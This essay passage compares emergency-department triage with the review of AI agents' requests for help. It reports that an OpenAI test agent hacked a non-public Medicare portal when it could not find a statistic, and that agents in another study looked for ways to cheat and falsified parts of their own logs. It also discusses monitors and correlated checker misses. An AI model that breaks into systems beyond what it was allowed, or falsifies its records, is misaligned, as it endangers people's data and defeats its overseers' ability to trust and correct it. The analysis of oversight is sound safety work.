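Triage can rank only the people who seek help. *Prevalence, Causes, and Adverse Clinical Impact of Delayed Presentation of Non-COVID-19-Related Emergencies* reports that visits to three hospitals fell from 48,734 in June and July 2019 to 24,129 in the same months of 2020, during the pandemic. Of the 256 emergency patients in the study, 134 had come late. Pain and fear still bring most sick people in eventually, but an agent asks for help only if its training or instructions lead it to.

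In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI intended the agent to use published statistics. When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it broke into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics portal instead of stopping to say so. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

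No ranking of escalations could have caught this, because nothing was escalated, and a miss rate calculated from the queue would not have included it. Suppose that agents take 100 high-stakes actions and ask about 60 of them first. With Perth's sensitivity of 93%, the ranking flags 56. A perfect ranking would flag all 60, but if agents asked about 80 actions, the original ranking would flag 74. The share of high-stakes actions that agents don't ask about could grow as they become more persistent. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their test environment, but a newer model, built to work for long periods, often kept trying.

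Manitoba requires someone to scan hospital waiting rooms every 15 minutes, which can catch patients who never register. Software that monitors agents can likewise detect a problem without a request for help. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the intrusion and called staff at once. This is plausible, but it is easier to build an alarm for a known case than for a new one.

Companies can also make it easier for agents to ask for help. One lesson ITPro lists is that AI should be allowed to give up. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. If an agent can report that it cannot do a task, and a person reads the report, the agent has an alternative to breaking in. Such reports should therefore count as escalations.

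### Finding out what happened

When a nurse ranks a patient too low, staff usually know within days whether the patient went to intensive care or died in hospital. Harm from a bad answer to an agent's request for help may appear months later in another organisation, with nothing to connect it to the request. If a reviewer approves a faulty change to a price list, customers may pay slightly too much for a year before anyone notices.

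The Medicare case shows that delays can be long even with good records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that the email went to a general inbox that staff checked only once a day, so nobody there read it for almost 36 hours. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of such risks. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), these include considering deadlines for reporting incidents but create no duty to report.

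A company that counts only the harm it hears about will underestimate its miss rate, and software that learns from those records will treat many harmful approvals as correct. Hospitals' records have gaps too, but when a company discovers harm, it can use its logs to find the exact request and answer, which a hospital can rarely do for a patient who died at home.

### What is easier with agents

Complete logs let a company audit every decision, including those that looked trivial at the time. The company has to store the logs where agents cannot change them, because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

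Developers can also replay an AI agent's past cases to see what a different decision would have done. Sax and colleagues could not do this with patients when they reclassified 5.3 million visits. OpenAI did something close to it when it tested new safeguards by rerunning a small set of internal sessions in which its model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The test was limited because OpenAI chose sessions whose problems it already knew about, and the model does not always do the same thing when a session is rerun.

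Second opinions are cheap, since a company can have another model check every request for much less than a second nurse would cost. How much they help depends on how often the models are wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, against a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. Suppose that one checker misses 10% of dangerous requests and a second, equally good one checks them all again. If the misses have a correlation r, both checkers miss

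0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

of the dangerous requests. That is 1% if the checkers are independent, 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2 and 7.9% at 0.77. Forecasts are not approvals, so the true correlation may differ, but a second model is probably worth much less than a second person who is paying attention.

Taking a vote among many models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. This suggests sending a request to a person whenever any model objects, although 15 models would also raise many false alarms.

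Finally, a company can change its threshold overnight, whereas new trauma criteria take time to reach ambulances. OpenAI, for example, began with deliberately cautious safeguards and has kept adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions. But a mistaken change takes effect for every agent at once, so a company could first try a new threshold on past requests and then on a small share of new ones.

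### Which clinical findings carry over

The arithmetic of triage applies fully to agents' requests. The share of false alarms rises as high-stakes requests become rarer, and a miss rate means little without its denominator. A shortage of reviewers raises the right threshold, just as a shortage of trauma beds does. Lowering the threshold doesn't improve judgment, so a company that misses too many dangerous requests needs to find out whether its threshold is too high or its judgment is poor.

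Some findings about errors probably carry over. Nurses and call-takers miss emergencies that lack the usual signs, and software with a list of known dangers is likely to miss a dangerous request that resembles none of them. A large middle category will be as unhelpful for requests as it is for patients. Re-triage is still useful, but more for correcting a wrong first ranking than for noticing decline.

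The clinical numbers do not apply to AI agents' requests. Maximum waits are based on the assumption that waiting does harm, and a 5% target for undertriage is based on the assumption that misses are roughly equal and independent. Trauma surgeons' willingness to accept many false alarms is also a poor guide, because a needless trip to a trauma centre wastes money and takes up a bed, whereas a needless request from an agent can make the reviewer less likely to notice the next dangerous one.

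The small average delay from undertriage at Kaiser Permanente is the result that transfers least well to AI agents. The delay may have been small because nurses saw that a patient looked ill and fetched a doctor whatever the assigned level. A reviewer cannot tell which agent urgently needs help by glancing across a queue of text.
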